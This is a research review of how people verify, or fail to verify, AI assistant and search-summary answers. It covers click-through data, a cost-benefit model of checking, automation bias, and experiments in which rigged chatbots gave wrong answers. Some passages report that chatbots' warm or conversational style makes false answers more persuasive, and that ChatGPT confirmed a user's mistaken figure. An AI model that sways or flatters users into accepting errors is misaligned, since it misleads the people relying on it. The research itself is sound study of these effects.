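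Nearly all of the effect came from summaries at the very top of the page. Hiding summaries that Google had placed lower down made no difference, although Google may place them lower for different kinds of searches. People were just as satisfied with their searches either way, and more than 95% in each group hadn't noticed any change or weren't sure.

The experiment shows that people who get a summary visit fewer pages that might contradict it. Some of those visits would have exposed an error by accident, even if the person wasn't trying to check. But the missing clicks shouldn't be counted as missing checks, because people whose extension hid the summary had no AI answer to check and were opening websites to find the answer in the first place.

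The largest set of records for chatbots comes from Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*. They studied desktop browsing in American households from October 2024 to July 2025, while OpenAI was adding web search to ChatGPT. People went directly from ChatGPT to an outside website in 5.4% of sessions, and from Google to an outside website after 31.1% of searches. Over the ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit of this kind, compared with 9.6% of households that used Google. The gap remained when they compared the same household's use of both services.

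The table sets the results of the three studies side by side.

| Data | What the researchers counted | With an AI answer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google page visits, March 2025 | Visits followed by a click on an ordinary result | 8% | 15% where there was no summary |
| Google searches, early 2026 | Searches with a click to any outside site | 28% | 46% with the summary hidden |
| Desktop browsing, 2024–25 | Sessions or searches that led to an outside site | 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions | 31.1% of Google searches |

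The comparison column runs from 15% to 46%, though every figure in it describes ordinary use of Google or something close to it. The figures differ partly because the studies covered different people and partly because they counted clicks differently. For example, Pew looked only at the next page each person visited, whereas Agarwal and Sen's extension recorded every click. A single click rate is therefore weak evidence of how careful people are. But within each study, people visited outside sites less when they had an AI answer.

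The figure for ChatGPT is the hardest to interpret, because people also use ChatGPT to write emails and fix code, and many of its answers contain no link. Outside visits were more common when the household was also browsing academic research sites (12.9% of sessions), and most common when it was also browsing sites for software developers (13.6%). Shi and colleagues also couldn't count users who read an answer and then searched for the claim in a new tab. That is often a better check than following a link, because the assistant didn't choose the source.

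The logs may be compatible with the 42% of news users who say they often click through, although the two seem to conflict. About a quarter of American chatbot users get news from chatbots. If 42% of that quarter often clicked through, they would make up around 11% of all chatbot users, below the 25.6% of ChatGPT households for which Shi and colleagues recorded at least one outside visit. So a minority could often be looking at sources. But the logs show that most people who used ChatGPT on a desktop computer at that time did not regularly follow its links.

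Asking people to judge an answer's accuracy may not make them open its sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to put questions to nine assistants and evaluate the accuracy of the answers. The researchers didn't mention the references. The students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking on about 12%, and were mostly satisfied with the answers they got. The evidence is only suggestive, because the study was small and students may already have known the answers to questions such as why leaves change colour in autumn.

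### Cross-checking health advice

People can check an answer without opening its cited sources, for example by phoning a pharmacist about a health question. Yun and Bickmore (2025) asked about cross-checking in general in a survey of 297 people from an online panel of paid survey-takers. Of the 63 who had used chatbots for health information, 12 said they had cross-checked what the chatbot told them, and 30 said they had followed its advice.

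Of the 63 chatbot users, 30 followed the advice and 12 cross-checked it, so at least 18, more than a quarter, acted on it without checking. The advice may often have been as harmless as a suggestion to drink more water, and Yun and Bickmore didn't establish whether any of it was wrong, so 12 out of 63 isn't an estimate of the checking rate, v. The sample is also so small that, even if it were random, the true share of chatbot users who cross-check could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 30%.

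People cross-checked chatbots less often than they did search engines, health websites, forums or social media. They also followed chatbots' advice less often, which Yun and Bickmore read as a sign of caution. This may also explain the lower rate of cross-checking, since people have little reason to verify advice they have already decided to ignore. When people did want to confirm something they had found online, they most often preferred to consult a health professional.

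### Does anyone rely on assistants alone?

According to media dependency theory, people depend strongly on a source only where they lack other ways to reach the same goal. Such dependence on chatbots for news is rare so far. Chatbots are the main news source for 1% of people, and those who use them for news tend to use many other sources.

Asking about a person's main source could still miss narrower kinds of dependence. Someone may get the headlines from television and all the explanation from a chatbot. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 33% of people who use chatbots for news value them for translating it into their preferred language. Some of these people may have no practical alternative for news they can't read in the original.

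It is harder to tell how many people depend on assistants for other subjects. Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information* reports that in Pew's October 2025 survey, 85% of American adults got health information from doctors and other providers at least sometimes, and 22% from chatbots. So most people have a professional to ask. But a woman who sees her doctor once a year and asks a chatbot about a new rash tonight counts as using both, even though only the chatbot has answered her question about the rash. The people with the fewest alternatives also don't seem to use chatbots most. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income adults use them for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults.

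For general questions, the evidence comes from changes in web searching. Shi and colleagues followed 1,008 households that began using ChatGPT regularly. Their searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose for about a month and then declined, and by weeks 20 to 30 they had fallen by about 39% of their earlier average. The households chose when to start, so something else in their lives may have changed at the same time.

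A better test came in February 2025, when OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts. Shi and colleagues compared those users with people who had used Google's Gemini, and found no clear overall change in ordinary searching. But households that had searched little before, and so had the weakest habit of looking things up elsewhere, cut their weekly searches by about 36%. They still made nearly two thirds as many searches as before, so they were some way from relying on ChatGPT alone, though an ordinary search may itself return an AI summary. The data end in July 2025, however, and Shi and colleagues note that by November 2026 OpenAI was reporting that ChatGPT handled a fifth as many searches as Google.

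Young people use assistants more than older people do, but less is known about what else they use. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 17% of the youngest group get news from chatbots, compared with 5% of the oldest. Pew found that 44% of Americans under 30 use chatbots for health, compared with 17% of those aged 65 and over. The institute also reports that 52% of people aged 18 to 24 get their news mainly from social media, video networks or chatbots, but this figure combines the three, so it doesn't show how many rely mainly on chatbots.

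Young people may also be less likely to have a newspaper habit to return to. Among 18- to 24-year-olds who hadn't read a newspaper in the past week, 56% had never read one regularly. A 60-year-old who doubts a chatbot's account of an election can go back to a paper they read for decades, whereas many 20-year-olds would first have to find one they trust. Young Americans are warier of AI, with 48% of under-30s expecting it to harm society, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. However, that question wasn't about the accuracy of chatbots' answers.

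## Why users stop checking answers

Most people who ask an assistant a question could also look the answer up, but that takes time and effort. Whether checking is worth it depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong, how likely a check is to reveal the error, and how much harm the error would do.

### When a check pays for itself

Let L be the loss to the user from accepting a wrong answer, and c the cost of a check. With an error rate of e and a catch rate of d, a check saves the user e × d × L on average, so a user who weighs costs against benefits will check when

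e × d × L > c

Suppose a tenant regularly asks an assistant about deposits, bills and notice periods. Acting on a wrong answer costs the tenant £100. Looking up the rule takes time they value at £2 and exposes 80% of wrong answers. If the assistant gets 4% of its answers wrong, a check saves an average of 0.04 × 0.8 × £100, or £3.20. That is more than £2, so the tenant checks every answer. The checks miss a fifth of the wrong answers, so the undetected error rate, U, is 0.8%.

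Then the company releases a better model that gets only 2% of answers wrong. A check now saves £1.60 on average, which is less than the £2 of the tenant's time it takes, so the tenant stops checking. They now believe every wrong answer, and U rises to 2%. That is two and a half times as many wrong answers as they believed before, even though the assistant makes half as many mistakes.

The tenant is still better off. With the old model they spent £2 checking each answer and lost another 80p to errors they missed, a total of £2.80 per answer. With the new one they don't check, and they lose £2 per answer to errors. If they had kept checking, the total would have been £2.40.

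| Assistant's error rate | Does the tenant check? | Undetected error rate | Average cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Yes | 0.8% | £2.80 |
| 2.6% | Yes | 0.52% | £2.52 |
| 2.4% | No | 2.4% | £2.40 |
| 2% | No | 2% | £2.00 |
| 0.8% | No | 0.8% | £0.80 |

The tenant stops checking when e falls below c ÷ (d × L), which is 2.5% here. At that point U jumps from about 0.5% to 2.5%. It then falls as the assistant improves, but returns to 0.8% only when the assistant's error rate reaches 0.8%. The tenant's costs don't jump, because checking and not checking cost the same at that threshold. So a more accurate assistant never leaves a well-informed tenant worse off, even when it leaves them believing more false things.

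Real users stop checking gradually, because e and L differ from one question to the next. The tenant might keep checking any answer that could get them evicted if it were wrong. But as assistants improve, fewer answers are worth checking.

### Costs the user leaves out or gets wrong

L covers only the user's own loss. Suppose the tenant passes every answer on to a residents' group, so that each accepted error also costs the neighbours £100 between them. With the old model, the neighbours lose 80p per answer and the total loss, including the tenant's, is £3.60. With the new model, the neighbours lose £2 and the total rises to £4. Checking the new model's answers would reduce the total to £2.80, but the tenant would lose 40p more per answer to save the neighbours £1.60. The same thing can happen when a nurse writes a leaflet for patients or an employee drafts a report for a client.

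The tenant also has to guess the error rate, e. If they guess 2% when it is really 4%, they stop checking and lose £4 per answer instead of £2.80. If they make the opposite mistake, they check and lose £2.40 instead of £2. In this example, overrating the assistant costs an extra £1.20 per answer, three times the extra 40p from underrating it.

People who have stopped checking may also take a long time to find out that they've overrated an assistant. While the tenant was checking the old model, they found about three errors in every hundred answers. Now they discover an error only if it causes trouble and they trace the trouble back to the answer. They could easily carry their good opinion over to a kind of question that the assistant handles much worse. *To Trust or to Think*, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, proposes that people generally treat AI advice in a similar way, seldom analysing each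 recommendation and instead forming rules of thumb about when to follow it.

### Complacency, automation bias and rare errors

Psychologists were studying how people supervise fallible machines decades before chatbots. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people work on a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions. The system failed to detect some malfunctions, and the researchers recorded whether the participants noticed them.

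In an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, some people used a system that caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, while others used one whose reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed, which the researchers called complacency. The result is weaker evidence that very reliable machines make people careless, because some of the people with constant reliability had a system that was constantly poor. They seem to have missed more because no change in the system's performance reminded them to check.

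People whose only task was to watch for malfunctions noticed them efficiently, however reliable the system was. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on having other tasks, which fits the idea that people ration their attention. Someone who asks an assistant for a figure while finishing a report is in a similar position to the busy pilots.

In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described a related problem, automation bias. In their simulated flying experiments with colleagues, people missed events that an automatic aid failed to flag, and followed its advice even when dependable instruments contradicted it. The effort of checking doesn't easily explain this on its own, because people could read the instruments at a glance. With AI assistants, missing what the tool leaves out may be the harder of the two problems to solve. If an answer about a drug omits a dangerous interaction,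 it contains no false statement for the user to look up.

Rare errors may also be harder to spot when people do check. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in cluttered images resembling airport baggage scans. People missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in a hundred did, because they had learned to expect nothing and gave up sooner. Some of the misses may have come from pressing the wrong key, since Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that people caught many such misses when they could correct their last response.

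If something similar happens with assistants, d falls along with e, and both changes make checking less valuable. With d at 50% instead of 80%, a check on the tenant's old model would save exactly £2, so they would have had no reason to prefer checking even when 4% of answers were wrong. The comparison best fits someone who skims a long answer for anything odd. A person who opens a guideline to compare one dose knows where to look, so the rarity of errors should matter much less.

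### Changing the price of a check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, directly tested whether people weigh costs and benefits in this way. Earlier experiments had mostly found that people accept wrong AI advice just as often with an explanation as without one. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that checking those explanations had taken about as much effort as doing the task alone.

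In five studies, 731 people recruited online had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people were on their own. Some people saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In small mazes, the highlighted route made no difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions, presumably because they could solve the maze themselves. It made no clear difference in medium-sized mazes either. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Checking whether a line hits a wall is far easier than solving a maze that size.

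The form of the explanation mattered as much as its presence. When the researchers wrote the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no explanation. When the highlighting turned blue where the route crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw that version.

In the fourth study, 114 people also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them a bonus of 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. Each person worked half the session at each rate. Shaw and Nave found that payment combined with feedback also improved performance in experiments on AI advice. In the last maze study, people could give up part of their reward to see the AI's route as well as its suggestion. They gave up more in medium mazes than in small ones, and more when the route was highlighted than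 when it was written out as directions.

These results fit the formula well. Highlighting lowers c and probably raises d, a bonus raises L, and people respond to both. But everyone in the studies had first practised with the AI and learned after each maze whether it had been right, so they had a fair idea of e. Users of real assistants seldom get such feedback. The explanations were also ideal for checking, because every wrong suggestion came with a visible fault.

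Explanations do worse when they don't make errors easy to see. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues) studied explanations based on the features behind an AI's prediction. They reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones, nearly the opposite of the earlier finding. The two findings are compatible because anyone can see a line going through a wall, but knowing which features a system used helps only someone who knows which ones it should have used. *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) tested several kinds of explanation in a game and a simulated radiology task. The explanations made people faster but didn't reduce their reliance on wrong advice, and sometimes increased it.

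An assistant's account of its own reasoning is probably more like the written directions than the highlighted route, because the reader has to follow every step and may lack the knowledge to judge any of them. A link to the exact supporting sentence is closer to the highlighted route, as long as the page is real and the reader opens it.

### Reasons people give for not checking

Maze tasks leave out workplace conditions such as deadlines, bosses and colleagues who might catch a mistake. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. Participants gave 936 usable examples of real tasks they had used it for, and said they had thought critically in 59% of them. Critical thinking here included setting goals and improving prompts as well as checking answers. In the written responses, 114 people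 described comparing an answer with outside sources or their own knowledge, and 23 described examining the sources the answer cited.

People were less likely to report critical thinking when they were confident that AI could do the task. Each extra point on a five-point confidence scale was associated with roughly half the odds of reporting it. People who were more confident in their own ability to do the task, or to evaluate the AI's output, reported more critical thinking. This could be a problem for people who use an assistant because they can't do the task themselves, since they tend to have the least confidence in their own judgement.

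The reasons people gave for not thinking critically correspond closely to the terms in the formula.

| Reason | People who gave it (out of 319) | Effect in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted or relied on the AI for the task | 83 | Lower perceived e |
| Lacked the knowledge, or otherwise struggled, to inspect the answer | 58 | Lower d, higher c |
| Thought the task was trivial | 55 | Lower L |
| Had no time | 44 | Higher c |
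| Thought it wasn't part of their job | 11 | Someone else bears L or c |

One sales representative had to meet a daily quota or risk losing the job, and used AI to save time. Even a two-minute check takes time that someone in that position can't easily spare. Another worker used ChatGPT for marketing campaigns and left verification to other members of the team. That is sensible if the others do check, but they may assume that the writer already has. Fear of the consequences of an error can also lead people to check. A pharmacist double-checked a professional development record because mistakes in it could lead to suspension.

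The survey can't show that confidence in AI makes people careless. Participants described their own behaviour from memory, after reading examples of critical thinking. Their confidence may also have been justified. Someone who has seen ChatGPT fix the grammar of 200 emails has good reason to read the next one quickly, and under the formula that would be the right choice. Lee and colleagues didn't record which outputs were wrong, so their figures don't give a checking rate, v, or the number of people who trusted AI with tasks it did badly.

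### What a friendly manner does

A user who can't observe e directly may judge it by how an answer reads. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on why people attribute human qualities to AI, argues that fluent language is especially persuasive because people normally encounter it only from other people. Users may treat a chatbot much like a friend or a trusted expert, even when they know it is a program.

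Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a conversational style makes people believe false answers. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and got an answer containing misinformation, in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy at treating cancer (McVerry 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

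People found false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar trace this to a common belief that machines are mechanical and lack human judgement. A conversational style seems to keep people from thinking of that belief and so removes some useful doubt.

They also varied the means of checking. Some people had none, some saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a verification button before they could go on, and some could choose whether to click it. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and the icon alone didn't reduce it. McVerry reports that nearly half of those who had the choice clicked.

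Because every answer in the experiment was false, that last figure is a rare direct measurement of v, the checking rate for wrong answers. The conditions were unusual, though. Checking took one click, which should have raised v, but people were asking somebody else's question and had nothing at stake, which should have lowered it. With no correct answers included, the experiment also can't show whether checking would have reduced people's trust in correct answers.

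In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. Each person also got a chatbot's answers, three right and three wrong. The chatbot was neutral for about half the people, while for the rest it opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the subject further. Everyone could look elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

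The chatbot's warm style had no detectable effect on how often people checked other sources. But when the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people agreed with it were roughly twice as high for the warm version. Yazan and colleagues think warmth sways people when sources conflict and they aren't sure which to believe. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining how they had decided, so most of the people it influenced probably didn't realize it had.

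This evidence is fairly thin. Warmth increased agreement nearly as much when the chatbot was right, though that increase narrowly missed statistical significance, so warmth may make people agree more in general. Warmth also had no clear effect on how many answers people got right. Still, the two experiments point the same way and suggest that style can harm even people who check. A user may open another page, find a different answer and still go with the chatbot's, in which case the check has failed and d is lower.

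### Some people check out of habit

The cost-benefit formula implies that people will check the answers to some questions and not others. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, only 54 of the 199 participants opened ordinary websites, meaning ones that weren't AI tools, for some of the six questions but not for others. Another 82 opened at least one for every question, and 63 never opened any. Yet when the researchers asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking only under certain conditions.

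People were no more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They opened at least one other page, counting AI tools, for a little over 60% of the questions, so v was probably about that high too. Judging by browsing records, this is much more checking than people do in everyday use, but participants in the experiment had a web search button below each answer and earned a little extra for accuracy. Many others had dropped out when they learned they would have to install the extension, so those who stayed may not have been typical.

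People were also poor at judging which questions the chatbot would get wrong, a judgment they need if they check only the answers they doubt. Those who thought a question was too hard for it were more likely to visit an ordinary website and to reject the chatbot's answer. This helped when the answer was wrong and hurt when it was right, and on balance slightly lowered their accuracy.

People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to consult other sources and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. Yazan and colleagues treat trust as something people had before the task. But they measured it afterward, so lower trust could partly be a result of checking, if people looked elsewhere and found mistakes.

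*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) found practically no link between trusting a chatbot and checking its answers. Pyae asked 153 chatbot users, most of them daily users, how far they agreed that they generally trust a chatbot's answers and that they double-check its information before acting on it. About two thirds said they double-check, and the correlation between the two responses was 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. Pyae argues that checking can be a routine, like proofreading, that people carry out whether or not they suspect a mistake. One participant reported usually trusting the chatbot but always checking its response.

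That plausibly describes how careful people work. An accountant can add up a column twice without distrusting the first total. It also undermines the assumption that people must become suspicious of assistants before they will check their answers.

The correlation is less certain. Pyae measured trust and checking with one question each, which tends to hide weak relationships. After removing five people who gave the same answer to every question, Pyae found a correlation of −0.12, with a plausible range from −0.28 to 0.04, so trusting people may still be modestly less likely to check. The participants were mostly young computing or engineering students, who may have learned to check answers in their training. "Double-check" could also mean asking the chatbot again, as trusting people tended to do in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. If trusting and distrusting users both double-check but only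 the distrusting ones consult other sources, a survey would find no link between trust and double-checking, even though independent checks depend on trust.

Lee and colleagues' results suggest another way to reconcile the findings. Workers' general trust in AI didn't predict whether they thought critically, but their confidence in AI for the particular task did, and Pyae asked only about general trust.

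Habit and calculation probably both affect whether users check answers, and the difference matters more as assistants improve. When the error rate falls to 2%, the calculating tenant stops checking and U rises to 2%, while a tenant who checks out of habit continues and U falls to 0.4%. The habit costs 40p per answer more than it saves, which is a small amount to pay if the tenant has overrated the assistant or if neighbours are relying on the answers. How long such habits last as an assistant improves is unknown, because all of these studies observed people only once.

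## What users do when the assistant is wrong

It is hard to study how people respond to wrong answers in everyday use because researchers seldom know which answers were wrong. In an experiment, they can plant the errors themselves. Shaw and Nave (2026) did this in three experiments with 1,372 participants, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses in advance.

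### Puzzles with a rigged assistant

Every participant got seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a typical puzzle of this kind, a mug and a spoon cost £11 together, and the mug costs £10 more than the spoon. The spoon costs 50p, but many people first think it costs £1, which would make the mug £11 and the total £12.

In the first experiment, 359 people worked in private cubicles at a university laboratory. Of these, 121 had no AI. The other 238 had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside each puzzle and could use or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. It sounded confident and gave a short explanation either way.

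People consulted the assistant on a little over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. People with the assistant rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people without it. Among people with the assistant, those who happened to face more wrong advice weren't significantly less confident.

In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 485 people the assistant on every puzzle but one, and allowed about half of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit cut accuracy on the puzzle without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. It didn't make people consult the assistant more, and they followed its wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time did (72.3% versus 74.6%). The assistant helped people under the time limit when it was right. Those who used it at least twice solved 71.3% of the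 puzzles on which it was right, but only 12.1% of those on which it was wrong.

In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and they found out after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for people without payment or feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong.

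The table gives the share of puzzles people solved in the first and third experiments. The last two columns include puzzles on which people could have asked the assistant but didn't.

| Group | No AI | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

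Payment and feedback helped people just as much when they had no AI. In the third experiment, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points in the unpaid group and about 19 in the paid group, compared with working alone. This difference could be due to chance, since each person did only one puzzle without AI. But there is no sign that payment and feedback made wrong advice less damaging, even though people who received them rejected it twice as often. Because the same people got both, the experiment can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback.

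### What the 73% and 80% figures measure

Press reports say that people accept wrong AI answers either 73% or 80% of the time. Both figures come from this paper. The 79.8% figure is from the first experiment alone, while 73.2% is from all three experiments combined, including people who had a deadline and people who received payment and feedback. In the combined data, people rejected the wrong answer and found the right one 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time.

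Both figures are percentages of the puzzles on which someone asked the assistant and got a wrong answer. Digital Today misreported the lower figure as the percentage of chatbot users who accept wrong answers, but most people could have accepted some wrong answers and rejected others. In the first experiment, people consulted the assistant on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was wrong and followed it on 79.8% of those, so they accepted its wrong answer on about 42% of all the puzzles where it was wrong, including those on which they didn't ask.

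Even that overstates the harm, because people without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong. Having a wrong assistant available lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, from 45.8% to 31.5%. If it made no difference on puzzles where people didn't ask it, all of that loss came from the 52.8% where they did. Dividing 14.3 by 0.528 gives about 27, so in every 100 cases where people asked and got a wrong answer, they gave about 27 fewer right answers than they would have without the assistant. They accepted the wrong answer in 80 of those 100 cases. In about 53 of those 80, they would probably have made a mistake anyway, and the assistant mostly confirmed it, much as ChatGPT did for the saver who thought the Isa allowance was £25,000.

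### Surrender or a reasonable bet?

Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave add a System 3, the reasoning an AI does outside the person's head. In what they call cognitive offloading, people hand over part of a task, as they would to a calculator, and keep thinking about the result. In cognitive surrender, people adopt the AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. Shaw and Nave consider surrender broader than automation bias because someone who surrenders has stopped deliberating altogether.

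The distinction depends on what happens in a person's mind, but the experiments mainly recorded which answers people gave. Shaw and Nave counted every accepted wrong answer as surrender. That would include someone who worked out that the spoon costs £1, then asked ChatGPT and got the same wrong answer. This person thought about the puzzle and compared the two results, but the check failed because both made the same mistake. People caught about 20% of the wrong answers in the first experiment, so v × d in the formula for undetected errors was about 0.2. The data can't show whether v was low because people didn't think, or d was low because they thought and still fell for the trick.

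The measure of offloading is also odd, because it counts cases in which people rejected the wrong answer and gave the right one, even though they seem to have done the work themselves. PsyPost's *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*, which covers a review by Trent Cash and colleagues, defines offloading more broadly, as any use of tools to reduce mental effort. Surrender is one kind of offloading under that definition.

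Accepting a wrong answer can also be reasonable. Someone who knows they are bad at trick questions, and believes ChatGPT gets 95% of them right, should follow its advice, even though they will then accept every wrong answer it gives. In the first experiment, even people who knew that the assistant was wrong half the time would have lost nothing by copying it, because copying would have got them about 50% and people without AI got 45.8%. People with the assistant averaged about 51%. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best choice when the system outperforms the person.

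The third experiment partly fits this explanation. With payment and feedback, people solved 64.2% of puzzles without AI, so copying an assistant that was right half the time now lowered their chance of a right answer, and they copied it less. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers they received, even though they had money at stake, could learn from feedback that the assistant made mistakes, and could test an answer to the mug puzzle with one addition. This is better evidence for something like surrender than the 80% figure, which comes from people who earned nothing for a right answer and never learned that the assistant made mistakes. Some of the paid participants may still have tried to check the answers and failed.

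The rise in confidence doesn't show whether participants thought about the answers, because people who believe ChatGPT is reliable should feel surer of its answers either way. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every puzzle, and they were as confident when the assistant had been wrong as when it had been right. That shows they often failed to notice errors, but not why.

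The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a newer experiment designed to rule out sensible delegation. The researchers used a model that was usually wrong on their questions. Accuracy was 27% without AI, 9% with it, and 16% with it when people were paid. People admitted that they didn't know 44% of the time without AI, but only 3% of the time with it. However, anyone who took the model for an ordinary chatbot could have thought it was sensible to follow it, even though it was usually wrong.

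A better test would vary what people know about the assistant's reliability. People who are betting that the assistant is right should accept fewer answers if they know it is wrong half the time, whereas people who have surrendered should accept about as many as before. Researchers could also ask people to justify their answers. Shaw and Nave expect surrender to produce shorter justifications, but justifications aren't among their main measures.

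In an article by Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw also argues that AI differs from earlier sources of advice because it is available at any time, covers every subject and rarely admits that a question is outside its area. These differences may well make people defer to it more. But nobody in the three experiments got the same advice from a human, so the results don't show that people would have been more careful with a confident friend.

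### How far the puzzles resemble real questions

Real assistants are usually wrong much less than half the time. If people accepted 80% of wrong answers from an assistant with a 5% error rate, the undetected error rate, U, would be 4%, compared with 40% at the experiments' 50% error rate. People might well accept more than 80% if errors were that rare, but U could not exceed 5%.

Trick puzzles also differ from most questions people ask. Their errors are unusually hard to suspect, because the wrong answer is the one that comes to mind first, but unusually easy to check, because a person needs no outside source. A patient may have no prior idea of the right drug dose, so a wrong dose may be easier to suspect than an answer that matches their first guess, but they have to find a leaflet or a pharmacist to check it. People could therefore accept wrong doses more or less often than wrong puzzle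 answers.

People in the experiments also chose when to consult the assistant, and in the first two, those who trusted AI more consulted it more often. The 80% figure therefore describes the people who tended to ask. Heavy and light users may have differed in other ways too, which weakens the finding that people's accuracy followed the assistant's more closely the more they used it. The comparison between people with and without AI in the first experiment is unaffected, because Shaw and Nave assigned them at random. Each person took part in only one session, so the experiments can't show whether people get better or worse at recognising an assistant's mistakes over time.

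### Fewer errors, but as many unnoticed ones

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people had to use AI. In the first, 246 Americans answered 20 logic questions from the entrance test for American law schools, and had to send ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, at least one message about each question. They got 13.0 right on average, compared with 9.5 for 3,543 people who had answered the same questions without AI in an earlier study. But when asked afterward to estimate their scores, they gave an average of 16.5.

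Their estimates seem to have followed from their opinion of ChatGPT. They thought it would score 17.7 on its own, an error rate of about 11%. When Fernandes and colleagues ran it on the questions 100 times, it averaged 13.65, an error rate of about 32%. Like the tenant who overrated the assistant, these users had more reason to check its answers than they realized.

The second experiment had its own comparison group and a promised bonus for accurate estimates. It included 245 people with ChatGPT and 207 without.

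| Average out of 20 | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Right answers people thought they had | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Wrong answers | 6.7 | 10.3 |
| Wrong answers people thought they had | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| Wrong answers they didn't expect | 3.8 | 3.9 |

Both groups overestimated their scores by nearly four points, so this experiment doesn't support the common claim that AI inflates people's opinion of their own work. That claim rests on the first experiment, in which the comparison group came from another study. In the second experiment, ChatGPT removed about a third of people's errors but left the number they didn't expect almost unchanged. This is a concern because someone who expects three mistakes has less reason to go over their answers again than someone who expects six.

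People were also bad at knowing which of their answers were wrong. A typical ChatGPT user was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 61% without AI, so ChatGPT didn't cause this weakness. But it means people who recheck only the answers they feel unsure about will miss many errors.

ChatGPT's users scored slightly lower than ChatGPT did by itself, 13.3 compared with 13.65. They would have beaten it if they had rejected some of its wrong answers and kept the right ones, so on balance their own judgement added nothing. Many seem to have made little use of their own judgement. In the first experiment, 145 of the 246 participants described relying heavily on ChatGPT, typically by pasting in the questions and taking its answers, while 53 said they had used it to check answers they had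 worked out themselves.

*Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) suggests that a fluent explanation can make people feel they have understood a problem when they haven't. *Explaining Too Much?* reports a later experiment with 559 people and similar logic problems, in which adding a summary of the model's reasoning raised trust without improving scores.

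People don't always overestimate their scores, though. In an experiment with 704 people, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that all groups, with or without AI, slightly underestimated their scores on a final six-question test, with no significant difference between groups. People may overrate themselves on some tasks and underrate themselves on others. The size of the gap should also depend on the model, because people who assume that every answer is right will overestimate by less as assistants approach perfect scores on questions like these.

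### Doubt, checking and reliance in ordinary tasks

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to chatbots that speak for an organisation, such as an airline's customer service bot or an employer's help tool. It distinguishes reliance from two earlier steps that researchers often conflate with it. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is comparing the answer with another source, which may or may not expose an error.

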